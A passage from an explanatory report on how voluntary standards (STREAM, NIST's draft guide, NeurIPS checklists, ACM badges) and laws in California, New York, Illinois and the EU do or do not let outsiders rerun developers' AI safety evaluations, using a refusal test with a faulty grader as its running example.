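*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is one of several voluntary instruments for improving reporting. It proposes a standard for what developers disclose about tests of chemical and biological capabilities, including what an evaluation tests, how the developer ran it, and how the results informed decisions. The standard drew on advice from 23 experts. Outsiders can also use it as a checklist. Reed and two co-authors (2025) used it to compare the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. However, a developer can describe a test in detail without sharing the code.

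NIST's draft guide from January 2026 covers how to choose benchmarks, run them, and analyse and report the results. It is also voluntary, but a government or a large customer could require it in a contract.

Conference checklists put more pressure on authors. NeurIPS requires them to state whether their paper provides code and data, describes its experimental settings and reports uncertainty. But authors may answer "no" with a reason, and reviewers aren't obliged to run the code.

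Artifact badges come closer to an audit. ACM awards separate badges for materials that are publicly available, for materials that reviewers found complete and working, and for results that another team has obtained. For the "Results Reproduced" badge, the two teams' results must agree within a reasonable tolerance. The refusal test could earn all of these badges even with its faulty grader, so a badge for safety evaluations should also require someone to compare a sample of the grader's verdicts with the replies it graded.

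Journal sharing rules seem to increase sharing more than they improve the code, and these instruments could have the same limitation. The instruments also apply only to developers and authors who choose to take part.

### What the laws require

The laws bind developers, but most of them concern documents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework for catastrophic risks and, when they release a model, summaries of their risk assessments. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires developers to publish a framework and gives them 72 hours to report incidents.

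A developer can meet a duty to publish a framework and still keep all its evaluation code secret. The framework might commit the developer to testing every model for dangerous abilities, and the summary might report that the model passed. An outsider couldn't tell from either document whether a grader had mistaken an apology for a refusal.

New York's legislature passed a bill in June 2025 that would have required developers to keep records of their tests detailed enough for third parties to replicate the procedure. Later amendments brought the act closer to California's law, which has no such rule.

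California's law gives auditors some leverage over false claims because it forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith. A wrong score caused by an unnoticed bug would probably fall under the exception. Good faith would be harder to argue if the developer kept repeating the score after receiving clear written evidence of the error, so auditors should send their findings in writing and record the date. The rule would not cover claims about the refusal test's scam messages, which are far from catastrophic.

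Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. Their value for evaluation code depends on their scope. An auditor who checks only whether a company followed its framework could confirm that the company ran the refusal test without reading the grader's code.

The EU AI Act comes closest to a right to rerun a test. Article 55, which Dhar and colleagues cite, requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate those models and conduct adversarial testing. The European Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can request access to the model and its source code. These powers belong to the Commission, so a university researcher who doubts a score can only ask it to act.

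| Instrument | Main demand | Who can rerun a test |
|---|---|---|
| STREAM | Describe the test and how the results were used | Nobody, unless the developer agrees |
| NIST's draft guide | Follow good practice in running and reporting benchmarks | Nobody, unless the developer agrees |
| NeurIPS checklist | State whether code, data and settings are available | Anyone, if the authors share them |
| ACM's "Results Reproduced" badge | Let another team obtain the main results | The team that checks the work |
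| California and New York laws | Publish a framework and report incidents | Nobody, unless the developer agrees |
| Illinois law | Publish a framework and undergo annual audits | Possibly the auditor, depending on the audit's scope |
| EU AI Act | Evaluate the model and document the results | The Commission and experts it appoints |

A law requiring developers to allow reruns would need to specify what they must keep and for how long. For each score used in a release decision, developers would have to preserve the prompts, settings, replies, grader and analysis script, and keep the model available to approved auditors. The three-tier proposal for NeurIPS shows how auditors could examine dangerous material in confidence. The law would also have to let auditors publish their verdict without the developer's permission, because a developer that could veto the report could leave the 94% uncorrected.
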